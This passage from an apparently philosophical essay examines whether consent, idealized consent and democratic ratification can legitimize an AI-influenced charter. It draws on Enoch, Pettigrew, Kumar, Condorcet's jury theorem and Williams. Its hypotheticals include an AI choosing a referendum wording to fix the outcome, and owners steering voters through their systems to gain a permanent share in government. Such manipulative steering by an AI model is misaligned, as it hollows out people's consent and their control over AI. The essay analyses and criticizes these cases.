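These communities may be free of outside manipulation, but that isn't enough for uncorrupted belief formation. The same filters would preserve a true creed and a false one equally well, so the members' beliefs fail the sensitivity standard. The shield is also an influence by the definition of Carroll and colleagues, because the children's preferences would have developed differently without it. A floor commitment that protected minds only against outsiders would leave these children unprotected from their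 parents' AI systems. If it forbade every shield, though, adults would have no defence against the manipulators that Shlegeris expects.

### Reflection without practical tests

A whole civilization could isolate itself from reality in a similar way. In 2022, a writer known as Larks objected that the long reflection might make people worse at thinking. A tribe with foolish enough beliefs can't hunt, and a company that misunderstands its customers loses money. If the reflection removed war, growth and expansion, ideas would face fewer such tests. They might spread because they are fun to believe, make people look good or threaten unbelievers. Larks thinks this has already happened more in universities than in private business, because colleagues' opinions matter more to an academic career than any practical result. And without growth, people could get richer only at each other's expense, so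 they would have reason to disguise claims on other people's wealth as moral arguments.

Larks was criticizing a harsh version of the proposal, in which the economy more or less stops growing. In Ord's milder version, only radical choices, such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy, would have to wait. He expects life and progress in most areas to continue, and compares the reflection to the Renaissance.

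Practical tests help against persuaders because a badly designed bridge falls down even if the engineers have been persuaded that it is sound. Such tests are much less useful for moral views. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that factory farms now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. We can't tell from the farms' profits whether this is right. MacAskill has suggested treating people's choices about where to live as evidence of which societies are better. Larks replied that a society could attract migrants while living off its neighbours, and that MacAskill's proposed limits on the size of countries might prevent the migration. These choices would be even weaker evidence if people relied on AI advice about where to move.

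The economist Robin Hanson worries instead that the pause itself would change what people value. He argues that many small changes can add up to an irreversible one within decades, so preventing irreversible change for centuries would take something like a world government. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many might come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. One of Larks's readers added that a safe world would lack the moral emergencies that lead many people to become altruists. The reflection would therefore partly shape its participants' values, even if nobody manipulated them.

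### Fanatics and sadists

Some people's values might spoil the reflection even if nobody had tampered with them. David Althaus, a researcher on long-term risks, worries most about malevolent people and fanatics. People with malevolent traits such as sadism may enjoy hurting others, and some regard empathy as a weakness. Fanatics follow an ideology that forbids doubt and treats anyone who disagrees as evil. Both groups may refuse to reconsider their values and may want others to suffer, which makes them more dangerous than people who are merely selfish or confused.

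In Althaus's pilot survey, 22 per cent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. Agreeing with this in a survey doesn't mean they would create a hell, and they might change their minds if it became possible. But Althaus argues that some might keep their beliefs and use powerful AI to make the world fit them.

Protecting minds from manipulation might help a little against fanaticism, which often spreads through propaganda and censorship. But it wouldn't stop someone who has thought calmly about his cruelty and approves of it. A strict ban on AI influence might even help him keep that view, if it also blocked arguments that could have changed his mind.

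### How much protection a reflection needs

Protecting people from manipulation isn't sufficient, then, because they can still be cruel, stop testing their ideas, or diverge in their views. A trustworthy reflection also needs participants who are willing to change their minds, and a way to find mistakes that doesn't depend on what everyone already believes.

Complete protection isn't necessary either. People have made moral progress over thousands of years even though priests, kings and advertisers tried to influence them. In the model, a small push stays harmless forever if the pull from good arguments is strong enough. A push towards the truth could even help, but people would need independent evidence of its direction to trust the result, as with the benevolent adviser and the flood wall.

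A trustworthy reflection must limit steady pushes relative to the strength of correction. If correction is very weak, the limit depends on how long the reflection lasts. The push must be less than one hundredth of a step to stay smaller than the wandering over 10,000 steps, and less than one thousandth over a million steps. So lengthening the reflection makes it safer only if people correct mistakes faster than steady influences create new ones. Ord, who would ideally allow thousands of years, is optimistic because of the moral progress of the last three thousand years, but nobody during that time had to argue with anything like a superhuman persuader.

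This also partly settles the disagreement over order. People may be able to fix their philosophical incompetence as they go along, as Ord expects, but protection against a steady push has to start much earlier, because they might not notice the push until it had changed their conclusions.

### Whether to admit AI advice

MacAskill has called simply telling AI systems to work out what is right and then do it "quite a reckless thing to do". He prefers to have AI systems supply the arguments while people judge them. This keeps humans formally in charge, but it doesn't remove the influence on their judgment. In the persuasion experiments, people were influenced even though they made the final judgment themselves.

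By 2026, MacAskill expected people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI advisers. In the interview with Wiblin, he says that many people won't have strong views and will be happy for the systems to guide them. He would give the systems broadly helpful drives to encourage people to think about their values and how their actions affect others, without promoting a particular moral view. Wiblin suggests that users might be disturbed to wonder how an answer had been slanted to improve them, especially if they disagreed with the company that built the system. Even a gentle drive, if all the systems shared it, would push a long reflection in a direction that a handful of companies had chosen before it began.

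Some kinds of help carry less risk. Ord imagines using narrower tools, such as Wikipedia, mathematical software and theorem provers. People can check a proof with a different program, so they needn't trust the one that found it. They can check many factual claims in a similar way. Moral arguments are harder to check, because nobody has a program that can tell whether an argument leaves out the best objection.

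The reflection could still admit moral arguments from AI systems if it slowed them down. In the 2026 contests, the systems lost their lead over coached debaters when limited to human length and speed. A civilization with centuries to spare could require that every important AI argument be published in writing, stay open to objections for a time, and convince people who had heard it only from other humans. Some communities could also reflect without AI advice, so that people could compare their conclusions with those of communities that used it. Where the conclusions differed, people would know which arguments to examine more closely, though not which side was right, since the advice might contain a discovery.

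Using several AI systems would help only if they influenced people in different directions. The commenter who wrote about the order of reading also suggests that moral progress has come from many people with different blind spots correcting each other, and warns that a few very productive AI systems could dominate that exchange. If those systems shared a blind spot, people could consult all of them without hearing the objection that would correct it.

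## Actual and idealized consent

A long reflection could discover the best way for people to live together without settling who may put it into force. People usually settle that by consenting. Healey (2022) notes in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* that philosophers most often explain the power of consent by the value of autonomy. People can hardly run their own lives if they have no say over what others do with their bodies and belongings.

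### When a yes counts

Medical ethics has a well-developed account of when consent is valid, and the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp published a standard treatment of it in 1986. The usual conditions are information, competence and voluntariness. A patient who agrees to an operation must understand what the surgeon will do and what could go wrong. She must be capable of deciding, so her agreement doesn't count if she is delirious. And nobody else may control her choice, for example by threatening to throw her out of the house if she refuses.

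Taylor criticizes the information condition in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, denying that ignorance or false beliefs make a person's decision less autonomous. If he is right, a lie must invalidate consent because of what the liar does to the other person, not because she ends up with a false belief. That would fit the flood-wall example, where the town seems to have given permission even though it relied on an engineer's honest mistake.

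Superhuman persuasion mainly threatens the voluntariness of consent. Faden and Beauchamp held that coercion always takes control away from a person, persuasion by reasons never does, and manipulation sometimes does. Manipulation can take control away without a lie or a threat. Suppose a surgeon earns more when he operates. His patient Tomas is calm, competent, fully informed and undecided. The surgeon knows that Tomas hates to be a burden, so he waits until Tomas's daughter arrives exhausted from a night shift before asking him to consent to the operation. Tomas signs the form. The surgeon said nothing false, but he chose that moment because it would get Tomas to sign, and he would have chosen it even if the operation had been a bad idea.

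A manipulator can also start much earlier, by shaping what the patient wants. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines someone who agrees to a very risky operation because school, films and parents have taught her that only productive lives have value. She sincerely prefers the risk to a life without work, but Pettigrew thinks her consent still lacks some of its usual force.

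### Preferences that injustice has shaped

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) defends a similar view at length. One of his main examples is a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Her society puts heavy pressure on women to do this, and she has come to prefer it.

Enoch starts from the idea that consent matters because it is good for people to direct their own lives. The woman's choice contributes to this only if the preference behind it is really hers. He argues that a preference is less autonomous if an injustice to the person shaped it, and that consent resting on such a preference may not make permissible what consent normally would. He doesn't think her endorsement of the preference is enough to make it hers, because very deep oppression would produce the endorsement too. The content of the preference doesn't make it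 defective either, since another woman might go hungry out of pure love in a place where nobody expected it. Nor can the problem be outside causes alone, since every preference has them.

Enoch adds that autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how much it contributed to the preference. A person can also make such a preference her own by endorsing it later, perhaps once she understands where it came from. And the injustice undermines autonomy only if it causes the preference in the right way. If a kidnapper happens to lock someone in a room with a piano, and the victim grows to love playing, that love is still the victim's own. Enoch admits that he can't say exactly what the right way is.

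Enoch's view differs from Williams's critical theory principle because the party that corrupts the consent need not be the one that benefits from it. Enoch imagines a music lover who gives away her instruments because someone lied to her about her talent. He thinks her permission may be defective even if the person who takes the instruments isn't the liar. On his view, a charter that benefits one company could lack valid consent because a different company had wronged the voters.

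But Enoch's account applies only if the steering wronged the voters. If the AI systems lied or hid their stake in the result, they probably did wrong them. If they only gave voters a year of truthful, friendly conversation, it is unclear which right they violated. Making the voters' preferences less autonomous can't itself be the wrong because, as Enoch points out, that would make his account circular. An argument for protecting minds would therefore need an independent account of what advisers owe the people they advise, such as a duty to disclose their interests.

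*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) raises two further problems. One is that injustice sometimes shapes preferences that seem perfectly autonomous. For example, a gay man who likes to solve his problems alone finds that he can't fight homophobia that way, reluctantly joins an activist group, and comes to value working with others for its own sake. Oppression caused his new preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices less autonomous.

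The other problem applies even more directly to AI. Pettigrew describes a society in which women's roles involve caring for others and men's roles reward self-interest. Both sexes develop moderate preferences that suit their roles, and the society satisfies those preferences. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether the preferences are corrupt, but on Enoch's account that depends in turn on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter. An AI system that taught people to want what it was going to give them would raise the same problem.

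In his 2026 essay, Pettigrew looks instead at how unjust pressure forms a preference. His character Holt never wanted children but has one under heavy pressure from a partner and society. Looking after the child changes what Holt notices, and games that once seemed dull become a way of growing closer to the child. Pettigrew thinks Holt could validly consent to a second child, because the new preference came from paying attention to parenthood itself. The patient who believed that only productive lives have value was free to make up her mind but lacked alternative ways of thinking. Voters who got nearly all their ideas about the charter from one source would be in much the same position.

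### The charge of paternalism

Telling the hungry woman that her choice lacks full force may seem insulting, and it could encourage officials to decide for her. Rees and Ichikawa (2024), in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, raise a related objection about sexual relationships between people of unequal power, such as employers and employees. They agree that these relationships can be seriously wrong, but argue that the wronged person may still have fully consented. If others insist that she couldn't have, she must give up either her belief that she was wronged or her belief that she is capable of consent. Similarly, one could say that the AI systems wronged the voters but that the voters' consent was real. This would treat the voters with more respect, but opponents of the charter would then need another reason to undo it.

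Enoch replies that the fault is in the woman's situation and not in her. He does not deny that she is an agent or that she is responsible for what she does. He thinks a lack of autonomy removes one reason against interfering but is not itself a reason to interfere. Other reasons against interfering remain, since interventions often fail and outsiders easily misjudge which preferences injustice has shaped. Outsiders may also miss that a woman is sensibly choosing the best of several bad options.

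Enoch also distinguishes two values that people call autonomy: nonalienation, which means living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the last word. The hungry woman's choice may not express her own deep commitments, but overruling it would still violate her sovereignty. Enoch leaves the question of how much weight sovereignty should have in such cases to later work, and he calls his conclusion dangerous.

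His reply makes it look better to prevent the systems from steering voters than to correct the result afterward. A rule against such steering would overrule none of the voters' decisions about the charter, whereas a court that annulled the vote would overrule millions of people. Enoch himself suggests that the state should try to prevent the unjust conditions that later make people's choices less autonomous.

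### When choosing the words decides the vote

Enoch's central cases involve someone who has done wrong. Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, instead considers a powerful party who sincerely wants to respect the weaker one. His example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each setting. She can't find out what the child wants by setting up a choice, because she already knows which choice each setup will produce. Kumar thinks that any party with enough power over another can manipulate any indicator of the other's wishes, even inadvertently.

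Suppose a city has an AI system that wants only what is good for the residents. It offers to take over the scheduling of hospital appointments, but only if most of them agree. It has drafted two questions:

- May the system schedule hospital appointments, so that the sickest patients come first?
- May the system schedule hospital appointments, in place of doctors who know their patients?

Both wordings are accurate, and a fair-minded lawyer would approve either. But the system can predict that 70 per cent of residents will say yes to the first and 40 per cent to the second, so by choosing the wording it chooses the result. Combining the two clauses wouldn't help, because the system can also predict how their order would affect the answers. If it doesn't ask, it is choosing to let the doctors keep the job.

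At least 30 per cent of the residents would answer differently depending on the wording. If nobody says yes only to the second question, 40 per cent are in favour either way, 30 per cent are against either way, and the other 30 per cent decide the vote without having a settled answer. The system might also steer them without using its predictions. If its developers trained it to write text that people approve of, it may choose the first question just because it rates it as better written.

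### Taking the choice away from the system

The city could have an independent office write the question. This stops the system from choosing the result, as long as the office doesn't ask the system which wording is clearer. The outcome still depends on the wording, but if the office has no stake in the result and doesn't know the predictions, nobody is choosing the wording to get a particular answer.

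Even if the city chooses the wording at random, whoever draws up the list of wordings can decide the vote. If the city tosses a coin and asks everyone the same question, the proposal has an even chance of passing, whatever its merits. If each resident gets one of the two questions at random, about 55 per cent will say yes, and the proposal will pass. But adding a third accurate wording that only 30 per cent accept would bring the average down to 47 per cent, and the proposal would fail.

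Random wording is more useful as a test, because the gap between 70 and 40 per cent would show everyone that the wording was deciding the result. The city could then require a majority under every wording on the list, which this proposal wouldn't get. That would make it harder to steer people into saying yes, but anyone who could add an unappealing enough wording could block a good reform.

Delay helps if people hear from other sources in the meantime, because the effect of wording might fade, as most of the persuasion in the experiments did. But if residents spend the delay talking to the same system, it has more time to influence them. It may also be able to predict which day they would say yes.

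Kumar thinks respect for someone's wishes requires more than one moment of agreement. People need room to change their minds and to notice what they couldn't foresee. A right to withdraw, which a permanent charter rules out, lets them judge the arrangement after living with it. That is closer to how Holt came to value being a parent. If ending the arrangement takes another vote, somebody has to word that question too. Letting each resident go back to the doctor's own booking list at any time would be safer, although the system might still influence how many people remember that they can.

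Kumar suspects that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power, though he doubts that anyone could remove it completely. The city could publish the system's predictions, ban it from modelling individual residents, or separate its roles. One commenter on *Consent across power differentials* points out that a boss's power at work makes consent harder in a relationship outside work. Similarly, a system that people rely on for medical advice perhaps should not ask them for political powers.

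Telling a powerful system not to manipulate anyone may not be enough. Another commenter observes that powerful people who dislike flattery still attract flatterers, who adapt to the dislike by flattering less obviously. Similarly, residents who demand a neutral question might get the one that looks most neutral to them among those that would still win.

All of this weakens the vote more as evidence than as permission. If a disinterested office wrote the first question in good faith, the 70 per cent vote may well authorize the system to take over appointments, even though it is weak evidence that this is a good idea. If the system chose the question because it would win, the permission is much more doubtful.

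### Consent from an improved self

A third commenter thinks that a benevolent and much cleverer being should sometimes steer people without their consent. The commenter compares this to a babysitter distracting a toddler who is heading for danger, and thinks a superintelligence should likewise steer adults away from dangers too complex for them to understand. On this view, the steering would be justified because the adults *would* consent if they were as intelligent as the system. In reply to a related suggestion, Kumar said he was very wary of it because of paternalism.

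The commenter's proposal replaces actual consent with idealized consent. This seems to solve the problem of corrupted beliefs by definition. If an AI system has misled someone, we ask what she would agree to if it hadn't. There are three main ways to describe the improved person:

- Full-information accounts ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. In Richard Brandt's version, her desires must survive repeated, vivid attention to the facts.
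- Ideal-adviser accounts ask what the fully informed person would want for her actual, uninformed self. Someone who knows everything about a city has no use for a guidebook, but he would advise his ignorant self to buy one.
- Coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, applies the idea to humanity as a whole. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes agreed.

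Philosophers developed the first two mostly to explain what is good for a person, not what she has permitted. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) discusses a broader view of this kind, that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. Carlsmith once treated this view as his best guess about ethics, but now doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard.

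#### The starting person

Most of these versions begin with a real person and improve her. If an AI system has already changed what she cares about, the improved version may keep that change. The hungry woman could learn everything about nutrition and still think her own health matters less than her sons' second helpings. If she had all the facts, she would also know how she came to think so, but whether that changed her mind would depend on values her society had given her.

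One could instead start from the person as she was before the influence, but somebody would have to choose the date. Choosing 2020, for example, would exclude everything that AI systems have taught people since, including things they were glad to learn. And someone who has talked to AI systems since childhood has no suitable earlier self.

#### The order of the facts

An idealized person has to learn the facts in some order, just as a participant in the long reflection has to work through a reading list in some order, and the order can affect her conclusions. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 different orders.

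She could try to avoid this by taking in everything at once, but one mind may not be able to hold it all. In 1994, David Sobel argued that a person who has experienced many kinds of life can't know what some of them are like from the inside. Part of living in a closed religious community, for example, is not knowing the alternatives firsthand. A year later, Connie Rosati argued that what a person can appreciate depends on her character and past, so there may be no single viewpoint from which she could properly judge every life open to her. If she changed enough to take it all in, it would be unclear why her verdict should bind the person she used to be.

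Carlsmith calls this kind of difficulty indeterminacy. He also worries about circularity, because people must choose between many ways of idealizing themselves. Their present flaws affect the choice if their present selves make it, and their idealized selves can't make it unless somebody has already decided how to idealize them. His third worry is that the view makes people too passive. He concludes that people can't forever try to approximate their idealized selves and have to create themselves instead.

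Yudkowsky's proposal partly avoids the problem by acting only where the different results agree. The more orders and people it includes, the less the results are likely to agree on. Agreement also doesn't protect against an influence that reached everyone, since all the extrapolations would start with it.

#### Who reports the verdict

No one can ask an idealized person what she would say, so someone has to work it out. In extrapolated volition, an AI system much more capable than the people whose wishes it was calculating would do this. If the system reported that humanity would, on reflection, want AI systems to have a permanent share in government, people could not repeat the calculation to check it, and they could not safely trust the answer just because they found it convincing.

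This bears on premise 1, that the procedures take people's beliefs and values as inputs. Versions that begin with real people clearly do. Whether the original position and the ideal observer do depends on what makes a description of the imaginary judges correct. If a description is correct regardless of what anyone thinks of it, corrupted beliefs can keep people from finding it but can't change which description is correct. If people's considered judgments are what make it correct, those judgments are inputs.

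### A contract that nobody signed

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a more basic objection to Rawls's original position. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a pale form of an actual one. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) compares appealing to such a contract to telling a thirsty person that there *would* have been water under other conditions. Enoch isn't sure the objection is fair to Rawls, but he takes the general problem seriously.

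A second problem is that hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the reasons a person would have for giving it. A doctor may give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because the patient would have agreed to it. But the patient would have agreed because she wants to live, and that wish seems to justify the transfusion directly.

Enoch answers the second problem with an analogy from science. A chemist can explain an effect by saying that a substance dissolves in water, without mentioning the molecular structure that makes it dissolve, because any other soluble structure would have had the same effect. Similarly, the transfusion could be permissible simply because the patient would have agreed to it, whether out of fear of death, love for her children or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. The answer works less well for what she would agree to if she were *rational*, since that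 may already depend on which reasons are good.

Enoch replies to Dworkin that whether hypothetical consent matters depends on why actual consent matters in the case at hand. He compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose refusal expresses a commitment central to her life. The other is terrified of needles and wishes he weren't. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the second patient, but that treating the first is at least more troubling because it goes against who she is. Asking what a person would accept can therefore help to protect nonalienation, provided that the answer reflects their deep commitments and not attitudes they would like to be rid of.

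Hypothetical consent can't protect sovereignty. Enoch describes a daughter who refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, but how much he eats is his decision, even if he would have decided otherwise under better conditions. Enoch thinks sovereignty is especially important in politics. A ruler who followed everyone's deep commitments without giving them a say would still be a dictator. He therefore considers it hopeless to base political authority on hypothetical consent.

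Enoch argues in his 2017 paper that hypothetical consent can represent a person's deep commitments, and he adds in his 2020 paper that commitments may not be fully hers if injustice shaped them. Together, these claims imply that if a system proposing to govern by idealized consent had wrongfully shaped people's commitments, it couldn't appeal to what those commitments would lead them to accept. Even if it had wronged nobody and perfectly calculated what they would accept, it still wouldn't have let them make the final decision.

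### What survives corrupted inputs

| Version of idealized consent | If an AI system has already shaped people's values | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Today's person, fully informed | fails, unless the facts make her reject what the system gave her | someone must choose the order of the facts |
| Her earlier self, fully informed | survives, if there is a good enough record of her | ignores how she has changed since, even for the better |
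| Whatever all the extrapolations agree on | removes influences that reached only some people | silent on many questions |
| Imaginary judges without anyone's particular values | survives, if people describe the judges correctly | speaks for nobody in particular |

The versions of idealized consent that survive objections do so by relying less on the actual views of the people whose consent they are supposed to represent. This matters less when idealized consent serves as evidence that a charter is fair, since an impartial imaginary judge may be a good guide to fairness. It is a serious defect when idealized consent serves as permission, because a verdict that doesn't depend on the voters' views is hard to present as theirs.

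The earlier self is the most practical of these options for people who are adults now. They could record their considered judgments before AI systems become much more persuasive, somewhat as patients write down which treatments they would refuse if they became unconscious. A later system would then have a starting point it hadn't shaped, and critics could check its conclusions against the record. But a patient who wakes up can overrule her instructions, and people in 2060 would presumably want the same right over what their parents wrote in 2026. Keeping or discarding the record would be an actual choice, and by then they might have discussed it with AI systems for decades.

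## Democratic ratification

A ratification vote has an authority that no calculation of people's wishes could have, because real people decide it. But AI systems can still weaken the result as evidence that the charter is good, as permission to put it into force, or both.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

A majority can be more reliable than any of its members. The French mathematician Condorcet proved this in 1785 for a choice between two options, one of which is correct whatever the voters think. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, his theorem has two conditions:

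- Independence: whether one voter is right makes no difference to how likely another voter is to be right.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.

If both hold, a larger group (with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right decision, and its reliability approaches certainty as it grows. When *n* voters are each right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is:

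Σ [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Estlund (1994) works through the case of three voters who are each right two times in three. Exactly two of them are right with probability 12/27 and all three with probability 8/27, so the majority is right with probability 20/27, compared with 18/27 for one voter.

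The gain is much larger in bigger groups. With 101 independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half the time, one common source decides every vote, and that this source has only even odds of being right:

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74

Part of this fall comes from worse individual judgment, because each voter is now right only 55 per cent of the time. But 101 *independent* voters with that accuracy would still produce a correct majority about 84 per cent of the time. The rest of the fall comes from everybody making the same mistake at once. Adding voters hardly helps, since even a million could not raise the chance of a correct majority above 75 per cent.

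An influence shared by all voters can also lead a large electorate to the wrong decision without determining any one person's vote. Suppose 10,001 people vote independently and a persuader changes how likely each of them is to be right.

| What happens to the 10,001 voters | Average accuracy | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pushes them | 52% | more than 99.99% |
| Rivals push half of them up to 56% and half down to 48% | 52% | more than 99.99% |
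| One persuader pushes all of them down to 48% | 48% | less than 0.01% |

In the last row, the persuader has to change the minds of only one in thirteen of the people who would have voted correctly. The count would probably be about 4,800 to 5,200, which looks like any other close vote. In the experiments on AI persuasion, single conversations changed the minds of a much larger share of opponents, at least for a while.

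A landslide such as the charter's 80 to 20 is no safer. Independent voters who were right 52 per cent of the time would practically never produce one, so something must have swayed many voters the same way. It could have been the charter's obvious merits or a persuader who talked to everyone.

The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that constructivists can meet this requirement if society has constructed the answer in advance. If people's values determined which charter was right, and AI systems changed those values during the campaign, the majority would have no fixed answer to find.

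### When a shared influence does no harm

Secret ballots keep one person's vote from influencing another's, but they don't make the votes independent in Condorcet's sense. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of jurors who think better of a defendant when the sun is shining. The jurors don't influence each other, but one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the day is sunny, and therefore that the next juror will acquit too. Parties, newspapers and AI advisers can likewise be common causes of many people's votes. If most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no more likely to be right than the leader.

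Estlund thinks philosophers have been too quick to conclude that opinion leaders destroy independence. He imagines someone who votes with the editorials of the New York Times seven times out of ten. If she might as well have picked the seven occasions at random, her deference makes her vote depend on other readers' votes. But another reader may recognize the paper's blind spots, or notice when commercial pressure has affected its opinion. If the paper is right 70 per cent of the time, the first reader will be right 58 per cent of the time, while the second must be right at least 70 per cent of the time to keep her vote independent of other readers' votes.

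Selective deference can therefore make individuals more accurate. In Estlund's example, a leader is right 80 per cent of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60 per cent of the time and are each right 60 per cent of the time. Both voters are right in 36 per cent of cases, as independence requires (0.6 × 0.6), but only because two strange patterns happen to cancel. When the leader is wrong, the voters are always either both right or both wrong, and when the leader is right, they split more often than chance would predict.

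Estlund admits it is hard to imagine what would cause such a pattern in a real election, and offers a second example in which the voters are supposed to be independent whether the leader is right or wrong. His numbers don't quite work, because when the leader is wrong, each voter is right half the time, but both are right in 23.75 per cent of cases rather than the 25 per cent that independence requires. Other numbers wouldn't fix this, because if voters do better when a fallible leader is right than when the leader is wrong, and nothing else connects them, their successes will be correlated.

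But a majority can be reliable even when votes are not independent. In the encyclopedia entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's conditions with more realistic ones. They assume that votes are independent once their common causes are held fixed, and that these causes help voters more often than they mislead them. Larger groups then do better, but their reliability levels off at the chance that the common causes favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither side. When the common causes mislead voters, as when every juror hears the same convincing liar, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

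The main question is therefore how well voters judge when their common source is wrong. Suppose 10,001 people consult the same AI adviser, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and then decide separately.

| Voters' accuracy when the adviser is right | Voters' accuracy when it is wrong | Average accuracy | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55% | 67% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 45% | 65% | 80% |
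| 100% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

In the first row, the adviser influences all the voters and their votes are correlated, but this does no harm because most of them still find the right answer when the adviser is wrong. In the last row, the voters follow the adviser blindly. Each is right more often than a voter in the first row, but the majority is right less often.

An adviser's general reliability is also weak evidence that its advice on the charter is sound. A system might give excellent advice on tax and health and still be wrong about how much power AI systems should have, particularly if its owner gains from the error. Voters who had learned to trust it on other subjects would be the least prepared to notice the error.

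When people share their sources in deliberation, their views become more alike, but each person has more evidence. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal for using AI to help people turn everyday experience into arguments that others recognize, since public debate favours those who know the right vocabulary. A nurse who knew why a staffing rule would fail could then persuade people who would otherwise have ignored her. This would give voters information that the common source lacked, unless the system also nudged everyone's arguments in the same direction while rewording them.

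### Williams on power and acceptance

Even someone nearly certain that a charter is good would not be entitled to impose it. Bernard Williams's work, including the critical theory principle discussed earlier, is the most relevant to a vote's authorizing role. Williams held that the first political question is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions for cooperation. A tyrant can secure order through terror, but terror is part of what people needed protection from.

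Williams therefore proposed what he called the basic legitimation demand, which requires a state to offer each person under its power a justification that she can accept and that makes sense to people with the values of that time and place. He thought the Spartans' rule over the Helots, a population they had subjugated, was closer to war than to politics. Aytac (2022) explains in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that Williams thought the demand came from the nature of politics, not from moral principles that philosophers bring to it. Some critics reply that he relied on moral claims without admitting it, but Hall (2015) rejects this charge in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*.

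Rulers can meet the demand too easily if they can produce the acceptance themselves. Williams's critical theory principle is supposed to prevent this by discounting any acceptance that is itself "produced by the coercive power" it is supposed to justify (posthumous essays published in 2005, quoted by Aytac). In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he describes how people could apply this to themselves. Suppose they believe that their society is just because their instructors taught them so. They trust the instructors because the system appointed them, and they trust the system because they believe it is just. Once they notice the circle, they can look for some independent way to judge the instructors.

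A person fails Williams's test only if somebody's power is the *sole* reason she accepts a claim. A voter who first heard of the charter from an AI system, then compared it with other countries' constitutions and still liked it, would pass.

### A fault in belief or a form of domination

Williams hoped that the principle would expose subtle coercion. Aytac argues that it does something else, namely detect a fault in how people form their beliefs, and that people can have this fault without anybody dominating them. Aytac's example is a ruler who discriminates against a group of outsiders. This gives the rest of the population, the insiders, a feeling of shared identity with the ruler, and because of that feeling alone they accept the ruler's claim to power. Their acceptance is circular, so it fails Williams's test. But the ruler uses force on the outsiders and not on the insiders, and may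 sincerely share the insiders' bias. Aytac concludes that the ruler doesn't dominate the insiders. (The outsiders, of course, have a complaint of their own.)

Aytac suggests a narrower principle. Acceptance fails to count only if the power in question is its sole cause *and* somebody exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept. This would still cover censorship, because forcibly closing rival newspapers lets a state mislead readers it never threatens.

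The difference matters for a vote that AI systems or their owners helped to shape. Assume that in each of these cases the influence is the only reason most voters said yes:

| How the charter won | Williams's principle | Aytac's narrower principle |
|---|---|---|
| The government bans rival AI systems, and the one that remains wins support for extending the government's power | the vote doesn't count | the vote doesn't count |
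| Owners use their systems to win themselves a permanent share in government | the vote doesn't count, if shaping minds is a coercive power | the vote counts, unless force lies behind the influence |
| A company that gains nothing campaigns for the charter through its system | the vote counts | the vote counts |
| Citizens feel loyal to a government that uses AI systems to oppress an unpopular minority | the vote doesn't count | the vote counts, at least from those citizens |

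The second case is closest to the original example, but Williams's word "coercive" makes it difficult. Before the vote, the owners can't arrest or tax anybody, and people can stop talking to the owners' systems. Only the charter gives the owners power that voters can't take back. Still, their influence produced the vote that makes that influence permanent, so this case is as circular as that of the instructors.

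If the principle is a test of belief, as Aytac thinks, it applies to friendly persuaders as well as threatening ones. If a vote fails the test, the owners can't cite it to justify their power and would need another justification, though this doesn't make them tyrants. The third vote passes the test because the company has no stake in it, just as the campaigner with the running water had no stake in the flood wall.

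### Newey's worry about the test

Someone has to establish whether power was the sole cause of people's acceptance of a government. Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, doubts that anyone can do this in the cases that matter. The natural way to check whether acceptance is "an artefact of power" is to ask whether people would have accepted the government without that power, but this question often has no clear answer. If a state indoctrinated a woman as a child, she rejects the state in some possible histories without the indoctrination and supports it in others, and the test doesn't specify which history to use.

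It may also reject too much. Schools teach obedience in many ways besides lessons on citizenship, and the state largely decides what they teach. But acceptance isn't worthless just because a school produced it. If it were, nobody would be entitled to believe Boyle's law, which says that a gas takes up less space under higher pressure. Newey expects people to judge whether acceptance is genuine by the politics they already hold, so supporters of the charter would call the year of conversations education and opponents would call it indoctrination.

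Newey calls it a "power loop" when an authority's attempt to justify its power is also an exercise of that power. If the AI systems explained to voters why talking with them had left the voters' judgment intact, that would be a power loop. A vote on what counts as manipulation could easily become another.

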